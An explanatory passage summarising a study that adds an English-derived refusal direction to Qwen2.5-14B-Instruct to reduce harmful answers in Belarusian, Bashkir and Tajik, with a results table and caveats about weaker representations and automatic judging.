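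An intervention can test transfer without any further training. Researchers can find a refusal direction by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones. Adding this direction should make the model more likely to refuse. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, took the direction from English and added it to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct while the model answered harmful requests in three languages with relatively little training text:

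| Language | Harmful requests answered before | After adding the English direction |
|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

Ivanova regards the effect as only partial in Bashkir and Tajik, where the intervention removed only about 53% of the harmful answers, compared with about 96% in Belarusian. The fall in harmful answers was about twice as large in Bashkir and Tajik when measured in percentage points, but the model gave fewer harmful answers in Belarusian to begin with. The English direction clearly influences all three languages, though not strongly enough to make the model safe in Bashkir or Tajik.

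The activations for harmful and harmless requests were also less distinct in Bashkir and Tajik than in Belarusian, and the refusal directions for Bashkir and Tajik differed more from the English one. The model may represent the difference between harmful and harmless requests only weakly in these two languages. An automatic judge scored the answers, so any errors it made in Bashkir and Tajik could also have affected the comparison.
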